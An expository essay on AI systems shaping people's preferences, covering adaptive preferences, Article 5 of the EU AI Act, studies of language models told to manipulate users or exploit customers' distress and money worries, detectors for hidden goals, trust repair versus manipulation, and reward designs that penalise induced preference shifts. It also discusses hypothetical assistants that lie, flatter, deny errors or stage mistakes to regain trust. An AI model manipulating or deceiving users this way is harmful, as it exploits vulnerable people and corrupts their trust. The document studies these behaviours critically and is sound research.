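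Three cases show how the standards differ. Sam smokes and asks an assistant to help him quit. Bob's feed leads him to believe in conspiracy theories. Rosa left school at 12 to work and hopes only for a steady cleaning job.

Hardship rather than software shaped Rosa's hopes, but an assistant still has to decide whether to take them as given. Philosophers call hopes like hers *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, compares them to that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes women in India who put up with abuse or malnutrition partly because they did not think they were entitled to anything better.

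| Who or what judges | Sam stops wanting to smoke | Bob comes to want conspiracy theories | Rosa learns to hope for little |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier self** | Approves, since he asked for help | Objects | May have no view, if she never hoped for more |
| **Later self** | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| **Informed self** | Approves | Objects, if he knows the theories are false and why the feed chose them | Probably objects, once she knows what else she could do |
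| **Meta-preferences** | Approve, if he accepts the method | Object, unless the feed has changed them too | Unclear, since hardship may have shaped them too |

The earlier self's judgment is right about Sam and Bob. But relying on it would also give a veto to a pupil who is sure he will never like novels, and it wouldn't help someone like Rosa, whose hopes were low from the start. The later self approves of all three changes, so its approval doesn't distinguish between them.

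The informed self gives the most plausible answers, but its preferences are the hardest to determine. Influenced Bob will say that natural Bob was the ignorant one. Other people can check which of them is right about the facts, but if they disagree about values, there may be nothing to check, as in the normatively ambiguous cases among the formal models. Knowledge may also not be enough for Rosa, who might know that evening courses exist and still be unable to imagine herself on one.

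Meta-preferences are easier to use, because people can state them in advance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should warn people before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Ashton and Franklin also expect meta-preferences to be relatively stable. For example, a burger restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish.

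Ashton and Franklin also point out a loophole. A recommender could change the meta-preferences first, for example by persuading Bob that open-minded people read whatever the newspapers won't print, and he would then agree to everything that followed. They say it is unknown how easy this would be.

An influence can be manipulative even if it leaves someone with a preference that they, and everyone else, consider an improvement. Suppose the assistant gets Sam to quit by inventing an alarming medical statistic. He may be glad he quit and still object to the lie, and both reactions would be justified.

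Elster and Nussbaum disagree about what is wrong in Rosa's case. Elster objects that her desires shrank to fit her circumstances without her noticing. He doesn't object when people deliberately train themselves to want less. Nussbaum measures Rosa's situation against a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as being safe from violence and getting an education. Her approach doesn't rely on judgements that hardship may have distorted, but someone else has to write the list.

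An assistant can help Rosa without settling this dispute by telling her about a free evening course and how to apply. This gives her information she can use to decide and leaves the choice to her. Showing her only cleaning jobs because she clicks on them would keep her in the position hardship put her in, while shaming her into wanting more would be manipulating her for her own good.

### Why later approval proves little

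People's approval of an influence is good evidence that it was good only if they are less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that an influence is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 90% of people approve of it afterwards if it was good. The figures below are invented.

| | People who approve of a bad influence | Chance it was good if someone approves | Chance it was good if someone regrets it |
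|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence leaves judgement intact** | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| **Influence also changes what people approve of** | 85% | 51% | 40% |

In the second row, approval barely changes the probability from 50%. Regret is more informative, because the person feels it despite an influence that pushed them towards approval.

People can find an assistant helpful even when it steers them towards harmful choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some discussed the options with a neutral assistant, and others with one that secretly promoted a harmful option. In the personal conflicts, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative assistants, compared with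 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). Yet between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. They rated them before learning about the hidden goal, so the ratings reflect ignorance of it as well as any change in what participants wanted.

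This reasoning doesn't discredit all education, even though schools also shape the people who later judge them. Graduates' gratitude alone proves little, but there is other evidence in education's favour. A pupil who has learned algebra can solve equations that she couldn't solve before, and anyone can check her answers. Good schools also teach people to criticise, and some former pupils criticise the school itself. Bad teaching then wins less approval, which brings education closer to the first row of the table and makes approval more informative. Bob's feed may lead him to distrust newspapers, but it doesn't teach him to ask why he keeps seeing the same kind of video.

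Another check is whether the influence would persist after the person learned how it works. A teacher can tell her class exactly why she chose a novel without weakening its effect. Bob might reconsider his preferences if he learned that the feed chose his videos because they kept him watching. Some education would rightly fail these checks, such as a school that punishes questions and then defends itself by citing its graduates' loyalty.

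### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans two kinds of manipulative AI. The first uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second distorts people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

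The first ban resembles the accounts based on hidden influence and bypassing reason, and the second resembles the one based on exploiting weakness. Both add a condition about harm that none of those accounts contains. Both apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, which matters for policies that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. However, the word "purposefully" in the first ban makes it debatable whether that ban covers such policies.

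*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes *process harm*, which manipulation does by undermining someone's reasoning even if the attempt fails, from *outcome harm*, which depends on what the person then believes or does. Article 5 covers only serious outcome harm. The airline customer who takes the voucher loses $270, which a court might well not consider significant, even if the airline does the same to a million others. The second ban also doesn't list emotional distress among its vulnerabilities, so a system that exploited such distress would be banned only if it fell under the first.

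### Measuring manipulation in language models

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both kinds of harm in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, investing and health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards with arguments for one side. In one version of the chat, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

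A model that often tries to manipulate people is not necessarily good at it. In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% otherwise. With and without that instruction, it usually changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally often. Both versions were more effective than the cards on three of the four measures for policy and for investing. For health, the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the cards did, but the version not told to was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing opinions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change.

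The measure of success has a serious weakness, because it counts every change of mind, even one due to a good argument. The experiments also had no group that talked to a model without a hidden goal, so they can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from having a conversation instead of reading cards.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) asked whether some models are generally more manipulative than others. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including a sale, a debate and a game in which players contribute to a common fund. Across the first five settings, the models' rankings for manipulation were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

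With only six models, however, a correlation between two rankings has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate general tendency. The settings also measure different things. The sales test counts false or misleading answers about a product, which is clearly relevant. The debate test measures how far the model moved a jury towards the false side it was assigned, and the game measures how much money the model kept for itself, which it could do without manipulating anyone.

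The settings also differed in what made manipulation more common. Instructions and incentives mattered most where models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do, while the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most where they could gain by misrepresenting facts. Zaman and colleagues predicted that their sixth setting, in which a model sorts someone's email, would belong to the first group, and it did for all six models. But a test that allows for the small number of settings gives p = 0.106 for the difference between the two groups of settings, so the pattern needs confirming.

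Jiang, Li and colleagues measured the exploitation of weakness most directly. They used 540 everyday decisions like the one about the refund and collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. For each decision, they recorded which of two options a model recommended by itself, and then instructed it to promote the other. Each customer message came in two versions, for example one saying that money was extremely tight and one saying that it was not an issue. The researchers then calculated

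targeting = (rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers) − (rise for the others)

Suppose the instruction raises the share of replies that use the customer's situation as leverage from 3% to 20% when the customer is short of money, and from 2% to 9% when they aren't. Targeting is the difference between the two increases, 17 − 7 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting removes any general increase in pushiness.

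Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they had been told to promote, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money worries to do so. In the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 points for distress, 10.4 for money worries, and slightly negative for customers who said they didn't understand the subject. When the instructions offered the model points for success and told it to consider the customer's fears, targeting rose to 11.6 points for distress and 15.8 for money worries.

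Two of OpenAI's models show that this behaviour isn't inevitable. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31.3% of replies when the instruction was open, but it exploited customers' money worries less than the corresponding statement from customers without them.

The study covers single replies to invented customers, so it can't show whether real customers would follow the advice. Tests of longer conversations often use a simulated customer instead. In *CogManip* (2026), a test of 13 models, GPT-4o both plays the human user and judges the result, so the scores depend heavily on how one model simulates people's reactions. This method calls for caution because Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than with real participants.

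Jiang, Li and colleagues also tested whether an outsider who sees only the conversation can recognise exploitation. Half the pushy replies exploited the customer's situation and half did not, so guessing would be right half the time. A small model trained for the purpose was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well. General-purpose models without special training were right at most 62% of the time. The trained detectors did worse on replies to vulnerable customers, possibly because comforting someone about money worries takes many of the same words as exploiting those worries.

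Establishing who is responsible for exploitation is harder than detecting it. When the model had instructions to hide its goal and sound like a neutral adviser, the detectors could still recognise exploitation, but they did little better than chance at telling whether the company had asked for it or the model had done it unprompted. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals helped considerably.

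## Trust repair and how it differs from manipulation

Suppose the airline customer who took the voucher later realises that the chatbot steered them away from a larger refund, and stops using the chatbot. The airline could remove the instruction to promote vouchers, or it could leave the instruction in place and have the chatbot apologise. Either might bring the customer back, and a company that counts only returning customers would see no difference.

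### Repair, dampening and warranted trust

*Trust repair* means trying to restore someone's trust after a failure, and *trust dampening* means trying to lower trust that is too high. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) recommends dampening after a robot makes a lucky guess, or a mistake that nobody noticed. The robot might warn people about its limits, show them its past errors or ask for help. If it predicts that it will fail, it should lower expectations beforehand. But if it keeps warning of failures that never happen, people may come to trust it too little.

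Repairing trust and dampening it should both lead to *warranted trust*, which matches how reliable and well-intentioned the agent is in the task at hand. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this aim with maximising acceptance. An agent rewarded for continued use has a reason to repair trust but little reason to dampen it.

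The definition of repair does not require honesty, so a successful lie counts as repair unless we assume, as de Visser and colleagues do, that everyone on the team is sincere and benevolent. The repair methods they list include blaming someone else, playing down the error and "gas-lighting", which means stating that no error occurred.

### What each kind of repair tells the person

*Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) distinguishes four things a robot can say after a failure: an apology, an explanation, a promise and a denial. The robot can also do better next time. If Alice's assistant understated the sugar in a drink, for example, it could explain that it used the figure for a smaller glass.

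| Kind of repair | Example | What Alice learns about the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Apology** | "I'm sorry, I got that wrong." | Very little, though she now knows that this answer was wrong |
| **Explanation** | "I used the figure for a small glass." | When the error might recur, if the explanation is true |
| **Promise** | "I'll check the glass size from now on." | Something she can test later, if the assistant is able to keep the promise |
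| **Denial** | "The label was wrong." | That the assistant may be as reliable as she thought, if the denial is true |
| **Corrected performance** | The next ten figures are right. | Direct evidence that it can do the task |

Chat assistants often can't keep their promises, because a promise won't affect the next conversation unless the software stores a note about it or a developer fixes the problem.

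### Regret and explanation in a game

In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had 66 people, mostly students, play a game in which they had to reach their base while avoiding enemies. A robot, secretly controlled by an experimenter, advised them by voice. Its first advice was right. Next, it reported that there were no enemies, and the player ran into one. The robot then admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it also gave an explanation (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), said "I am really sorry", did both or did neither.

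Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale after the failure, then rose to 4.44 after the message. The last column below gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the group's trust had not really changed.

| What the robot added | People | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.199 |
| Explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| Regret | 16 | 0.056 |
| Regret and explanation | 18 | < 0.001 |

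Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Before the robot had said anything different to any group, the group that would hear both messages had already lost more trust than the groups that would hear only one. It therefore had more trust to regain, and it still ended with less trust than the group that heard neither message.

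The messages also had no significant effect on whether people said they would follow the robot's next piece of advice. This willingness dropped from 6.09 to 4.43 on average. (The paper describes the scale as having six points, so it must have misreported either the scale or the higher average.)

Some players said the explanation reassured them, while others were unsettled to learn that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities. The explanation may have served its purpose for the second group even though it didn't restore their trust, because a robot that mistakes an enemy for an ally may deserve less trust.

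### A robot that delivers medicine

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust over a longer period. It analysed data from 16 people, who each played 60 rounds of an online game set in a hospital. In each round, the player either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control, and then did a counting task. When the robot worked alone, it succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation that described a fix, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

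The researchers fitted a model in which trust is either high or low, and estimated how each event changes it:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot succeeds** | 100% | 21% |
| **Robot fails, short explanation** | 83% | 0% |
| **Robot fails, long explanation** | 74% | 10% |
| **Robot fails, apology and promise** | 67% | 4% |
| **Robot fails, denial** | 88% | 0% |
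| **Player takes control** | 14% | 0% |

Denial was the best message for keeping trust high, and the long explanation was best for restoring low trust, but success had a larger effect than any message. At these rates, a player with low trust would take about 13 rounds on average to regain high trust through successes alone, or about 11 if a long explanation followed every failure.

These estimates are uncertain because sixteen people playing 60 rounds would see at most about 240 failures, divided among four messages. The robot also gave a message after every failure, so the study can't show whether any of the messages works better than silence.

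None of the messages made the robots more reliable. One long explanation said that staff had cleaned a camera lens, so the mistake wouldn't happen again, but the success rate stayed at 75%. (Each round featured a robot with a different name, so players never saw the same one break its word.)

The scoring rules show what trusting the robot cost the players. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and taking control always earned 30. On average, sending the robot alone earned

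0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

This is 17.5 points less than taking control, and the robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match it. Unless players valued the effort they saved at more than 17.5 points, any message that restored their trust left them worse off.

Mangalindan and colleagues say that designers shouldn't use denial to hide a robot's fault, though a robot may truthfully deny having made a mistake. The same reasoning should apply to an explanation in which a robot claims a fix when nothing has improved.

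### Where repair fails or wears off

In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert found the research on human–robot interaction too fragmented to say whether trust repair strategies work. Their later meta-analysis of 22 studies showed that apologies are sometimes not enough to repair trust, as Hindi reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025).

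The results may vary partly because there are different kinds of failure. Kox and colleagues cite earlier research in which an apology worked best after a failure of competence, while denial worked better after a failure of integrity. If that holds generally, an agent rewarded for regaining trust could learn to deny wrongdoing when it has been dishonest.

Denial may have other drawbacks. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), it made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after both kinds of failure. The study also found that people with a trusting disposition were more receptive to apologies, and suggests that robots should assess this trait. Doing so might help a robot respond appropriately, but Williams and colleagues' model used similar information to identify users it could exploit.

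Repair also becomes less effective with repetition. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes, according to Innovation Toronto. After three failures, each followed by an attempt at repair, none of the four strategies had fully restored trust, the University of Michigan reports. This could be sensible, since a robot that has failed three times may deserve less trust. Esterwood advises that robots should master a new task before they try to repair trust in their ability to do it.

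Distrust can also outlast its cause. Esterwood told the University of Michigan School of Information that a robot that has improved may get no chance to show it, and Robert adds that people may work around the robot. People who avoid the robot never see it succeed, so they keep avoiding it. In the model of the delivery game, low trust never recovered in a round when the player took control.

In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment with a robot that repeatedly broke people's trust, compensation repaired trust most effectively. Compensation makes up for some of the harm, which words alone can't do, but it doesn't show that the robot will do better. If the airline pays its customer the difference but leaves the chatbot's instruction in place, the chatbot will mislead the next customer too.

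### Trust that is good enough

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose moving from trust repair to *trust satisficing*, which means keeping trust at a "good enough" level for the task. They have in mind dangerous work such as search and rescue, where trust can change even if nothing has gone wrong, for instance because a robot has moved further away. The amount of trust a team needs also changes as its task does. Webb and Hunt therefore keep repair as one of several options:

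- raise trust, by repairing or building it
- dampen trust, if the robot's abilities no longer suit the task
- reduce the trust that the task requires, by giving people more control

The most useful addition is to reduce how much people need to trust the agent. Suppose a robot is watching a building when a civilian needs help to get away. The robot should let a person decide which matters more, rather than ask its team to trust its judgement. An assistant that is unreliable about drug doses could show Alice the official dosage table, so that she doesn't have to rely on its answer.

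The proposal's weakness is that a mission may need people to trust the robot more than it deserves. Under time pressure, it may be easier to make people more confident than to change the plan. Webb and Hunt offer two other options that guard against this, but they also recommend *trust priming*, shaping people's expectations of a robot in advance. They cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which what people were told about a chatbot influenced how trustworthy and capable it seemed. Priming should make trust more accurate if it explains where a robot tends to fail, but less accurate if it only makes the robot sound impressive.

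### One apology, two assistants

Regained trust is a poor measure of successful repair, as an invented example shows. A user is right 65% of the time when she answers questions by herself. She stopped relying on an assistant after it made a mistake. It apologises, and she goes back to using all its answers.

The apology raises her trust by the same amount whether the assistant is right 80% or 55% of the time. But it raises her accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 10 in the second.

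She might also rely on it for only some questions. If she uses its answer for a share *r* of them, chosen at random, and it is right *a*% of the time, her accuracy in per cent is

65 + r(a − 65)

More reliance therefore helps her if *a* is above 65 and harms her if it is below. A user who is right only 50% of the time on their own would gain from either assistant, so the right amount of reliance depends on the person as well as the agent.

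Now suppose she doesn't know which assistant she has, and thinks the two are equally likely. The table shows how her estimate should change with what she sees:

| What she has seen so far | Chance that it is the better assistant | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 50% | 67.5% |
| **A mistake** | 31% | 62.7% |
| **A mistake and an apology** | 31% | 62.7% |
| **The same, then one right answer** | 39% | 64.8% |
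| **The same, then two right answers** | 48% | 67.1% |

She was right to stop relying on the assistant after its mistake, because its expected accuracy had fallen below her own, which was 65%. The apology doesn't change that expectation, because both assistants apologise after every mistake. Two correct answers, which she could check without relying on them, give her a reason to rely on the assistant again.

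An apology is evidence that an assistant is better only if better assistants are more likely to apologise, for example because they notice their own errors. But developers can train any model to apologise when a user complains. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, models often apologised without withdrawing the disputed claim.

### Five criteria

The research suggests several ways to tell honest repair from manipulation:

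1. **Trust moves towards what is warranted.** This is Lee and See's aim, and de Visser and colleagues adopt it too.
2. **The agent offers evidence about its reliability, or someone really corrects the fault.** Mirsky and colleagues recommend basing an agent's statements of confidence on evidence from the task and on demonstrated performance. Esterwood's advice to master the task first points the same way.
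3. **The agent also lowers trust when it is too high.** De Visser and colleagues and Webb and Hunt pair repair with dampening, and Mirsky and colleagues describe interventions that reduce unearned trust.
4. **The method still works if the person knows about it.** This is an inference, and applies to trust the same check as for Bob's feed.
5. **The person can still refuse.** Mirsky and colleagues say that an agent's wish for more autonomy shouldn't override the limits its user has set. Applying this to trust is an inference, and it would rule out an assistant that keeps apologising until the user gives in.

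Using these points together as a test for manipulation is also an inference. The researchers propose the first three as goals for good design, not as a way to identify bad influence.

The first criterion is harder to check than the third because a developer has to know how reliable the agent is at a particular task, which is difficult if nobody finds out whether its answers were right. To check the third, a developer could look at cases where users relied on wrong answers and count how often the agent had warned them. If it apologises whenever users lose confidence but never warns them when they are too confident, it is probably serving the company's interest in keeping them.

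### Four hard cases

An assistant apologises for a wrong answer, but nobody has corrected the fault behind it. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the user had trusted it too little, the apology moves her trust closer to the level the assistant warrants. This is luck, because the same apology would also have raised her trust in an assistant that is right 55% of the time. The apology therefore fails the second criterion.

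Such an apology can simply acknowledge the harm, so it isn't always manipulative. The assistant could also say that it gets about one in five of these questions wrong and that this hasn't changed, which would give the user a reason to trust it to the right degree.

Suppose an assistant has answered 100 questions and got 55 right, including 18 of 20 about recipes but only 37 of 80 about medicines. When Alice is about to ask about a medicine, the assistant tells her that it got 18 of its last 20 recipe questions right. The statement is true and offers evidence of reliability, so it seems to meet the second criterion. But it is selective, and it moves her trust away from the 46% level that the assistant's record on medicines supports.

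Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true. The second criterion should therefore require evidence representative of the task. The fourth criterion also covers this case, since the recipe score would lose its effect if Alice knew why the assistant had chosen it.

Alice's assistant rightly recommends a daily walk, and she is more likely to go if it speaks warmly. Warmth isn't evidence of competence, because a developer can give any model a warm tone, and that tone could increase her chance of following bad advice just as much.

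Whether the warmth is acceptable depends on how it affects Alice. If she already accepts the advice and the tone only makes it more pleasant to follow, her view of the assistant's reliability hasn't changed, and the warmth is ordinary encouragement. If she concludes that the assistant must know more about health because it is kind, her trust has risen without evidence. A developer could test this by giving some people a warm version and others a plain one, then asking both groups how often they think the advice is right. If the warm group walks more but gives the same estimate, the warmth is probably motivating them without inflating their trust.

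Suppose an assistant deliberately makes small mistakes so that it can apologise for them gracefully. Because the mistakes and the recovery are both staged, they give the user no real evidence of its reliability, though her trust might end up at the right level if it was too low before. She also has to put up with the mistakes, and she would be angry to learn that they were staged.

The robot that Chen and colleagues simulated is harder to judge. It dropped bottles on purpose so that people would take the fragile glass away from it. This lowered trust that was too high, which meets the first and third criteria, but the evidence was misleading, which fails the second.

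### Agents that agree, and agents people helped to design

People can come to trust an agent too much even if it never has to repair their trust, for example because it agrees with them, as Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic advisers did. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang examined which kinds of agreement have this effect, according to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026). They had people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either kept its opinion or shifted it towards the user's, and was either complimentary or neutral in tone.

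People became suspicious when the chatbot both shifted its opinion and paid compliments. When it shifted its opinion in a neutral tone, they noticed the change less, and many found the chatbot more authentic. Warning people about flattery might therefore make them watch for compliments and miss the agreement that misleads them. Sun and Wang propose that agents signal when they adapt an answer to what the user has said, and let users control the amount of adaptation. These proposals fit the fourth and fifth criteria, but the experiment didn't test whether they would reduce misplaced trust.

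*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) found signs that openness and user control may not be enough. Twelve people in the UK helped design agents that would represent their preferences about household energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from survey answers, and in an interview the person corrected the description and tried out the resulting agent. Most felt their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could.

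The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about the same five scenarios, and their answers matched only in part. The agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell argues that helping to design an agent and seeing how it works can act as an "overtrust engine" that builds trust while hiding such mismatches. The study was small and had no comparison group that received a ready-made agent, so it can't show that participation caused the trust.

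Fell's participants could read and change the descriptions of themselves, and most wanted an agent that acted only with their permission. So people may trust an agent more than its performance justifies even when it is open about how it works and leaves them free to refuse. Few people have settled views on household energy, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether an agent is reporting a preference they already had or giving them a new one. Fell couldn't detect the mismatch from participants' approval, and found it only by comparing participants' answers with those the agents had given independently.

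## Objectives and feedback that do not reward influence

Fell could detect the mismatch because participants had also answered the questions without their agents. Developers can use the same idea in training by scoring an agent against something it can't influence, such as the preferences a person would have had without it or the real result of its advice. These methods try to remove what an agent gains by changing people, whereas a shorter planning horizon only limits it.

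### Penalising predicted shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict a recommender's influence on people's preferences before release, and to penalise it:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a user model on these records to infer each person's current preferences and predict their next choice.
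3. Let the new recommender interact with the user model many times, to see where people's preferences are likely to go.
4. Train the recommender on these simulated people, with a reward that penalises unwanted shifts.

The records contain choices but not preferences, so the second step needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The researchers assume that people usually pick what they like most, with some randomness.

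For every item a person picks, the reward adds up the item's value to the person as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with a random feed. The random feed stands in for having no recommender. Ideally, the baseline would be someone who could see all the available content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

The three scores work well for Bob if he starts in his natural state. Once he is a believer, each further conspiracy theory earns 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving him alone from the start earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 per step, so the system leaves him alone at any horizon. But if Bob is already a believer and would lose interest on his own, showing him another theory soon earns 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, while letting him lose interest earns 10 − 100 + 10 = −80, so the penalty leads the system to keep him a believer.

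Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. These users drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. The researchers also made users more predictable in two regions of the range of possible preferences, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. The table shows average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs:

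| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One step at a time, no penalty** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| **Planning ahead, no penalty** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| **One step at a time, with penalty** | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| **Planning ahead, with penalty** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but the items people ended up choosing would have been worth nothing to them under their initial preferences. The penalty kept people's preferences much closer to both baselines, but it reduced engagement by 30% for the recommender that planned ahead. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, though a company might not accept one that large.

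A real developer would have to rely on the learned user model both to train the recommender and to evaluate it. A penalised recommender trained this way still scored 15.52 when evaluated against users' true preferences. The user model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the score of the manipulative, unpenalised one, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. A developer who set a minimum score for release might therefore release a harmful system.

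The random feed is also a questionable baseline, because in the simulation it too moved people's preferences, towards the region opposite the one the recommenders favoured. Developers of a chat assistant would need another baseline, perhaps an older model, since random replies would make no sense. Ashton and Franklin object that the baseline takes no account of whether people welcome a change. If someone asks a music service to help them learn to enjoy jazz, the penalty would count its success as a harmful shift.

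Developers can also use a model of users for the opposite purpose. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language-model agent trained to increase the engagement that such a model predicts, with no penalty of this kind in its reward. The agent achieved the highest simulated engagement of the systems compared.

### Giving no credit for changed preferences

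Somebody has to decide how large a penalty should be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid this by giving the agent no credit for whatever it gains by changing the person. They start from a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. A simple diagram for a news feed has two paths from the agent's action to its reward:

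- recommendation → reader's loyalty to the site → clicks
- recommendation → reader's preferences → clicks

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if, in a causal diagram, a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues think it is fair for a site to earn loyalty through good service, but that it shouldn't try to change what readers want. Their method therefore removes the arrow from the recommendation to the reader's preferences, but only when calculating the reward.

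Let *a* be the action under consideration and *ā* a default action. Write S for the rest of the world and Z for the reader's preferences. Ordinary training scores the action by

R(S after *a*, Z after *a*)

while the path-specific objective uses

R(S after *a*, Z after *ā*)

The calculation estimates how many clicks the recommendation would earn if the reader's preferences developed as they would have after the default action. To predict those preferences, developers can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume that preferences stay as they are now. The prediction must not depend on what the agent does, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the reader's preferences.

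Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent will take the short path, so it still responds to changes that it has no reason to cause.

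Scoring every step by a person's initial preferences rewarded an assistant for frightening Charlie about dehydration, because he then drank the amount he had originally wanted. But if Charlie's state of mind is the protected part of the diagram, the path-specific calculation leaves out any water he drinks out of fear, so the assistant has no reason to frighten him.

The calculation combines the effects of one action with the preferences that would have followed another, and nobody can observe both in the same person. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't measure the result beyond a single step, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that it is often unclear which variables and arrows belong in the causal diagram. They describe training on a deliberately inaccurate causal model as *hiding* an incentive from the system, since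 influencing people would still increase its reward in the real world.

Developers must also decide which parts of a person to protect. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied the method to two small games. In one, a player could gain by lying to an opponent, and cutting the path through the opponent's decision removed that incentive. But an adviser is useful mainly because it affects people's decisions, and a tutor because it changes what pupils know. If developers cut those paths completely, the agent would get no credit for good advice or teaching either.

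### Influence as a side effect

An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them. Suppose a feed chooses ten articles for a reader, either all balanced or all extreme. She clicks on half of the balanced ones. After one extreme article, she comes to prefer extreme articles and clicks on 90% of the rest. The table uses invented numbers to show how many clicks each method of scoring expects:

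| Chance that she clicks on the first extreme article | Ordinary score: extreme / balanced | Path-specific score: extreme / balanced | Path-specific choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 8.5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | Balanced |
| **60%** | 8.7 / 5 | 6 / 5 | Extreme |

In the first row, extreme articles earn reward only because they change her views, so the path-specific objective removes the reason to show them. In the second row, she already slightly prefers extreme articles, so the agent shows them to satisfy her current taste, and this still changes her views.

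Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and training periodically replaced the worst-performing systems with copies of the best. All three ways of estimating the default preferences reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and some occurred even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift whatever its incentives.

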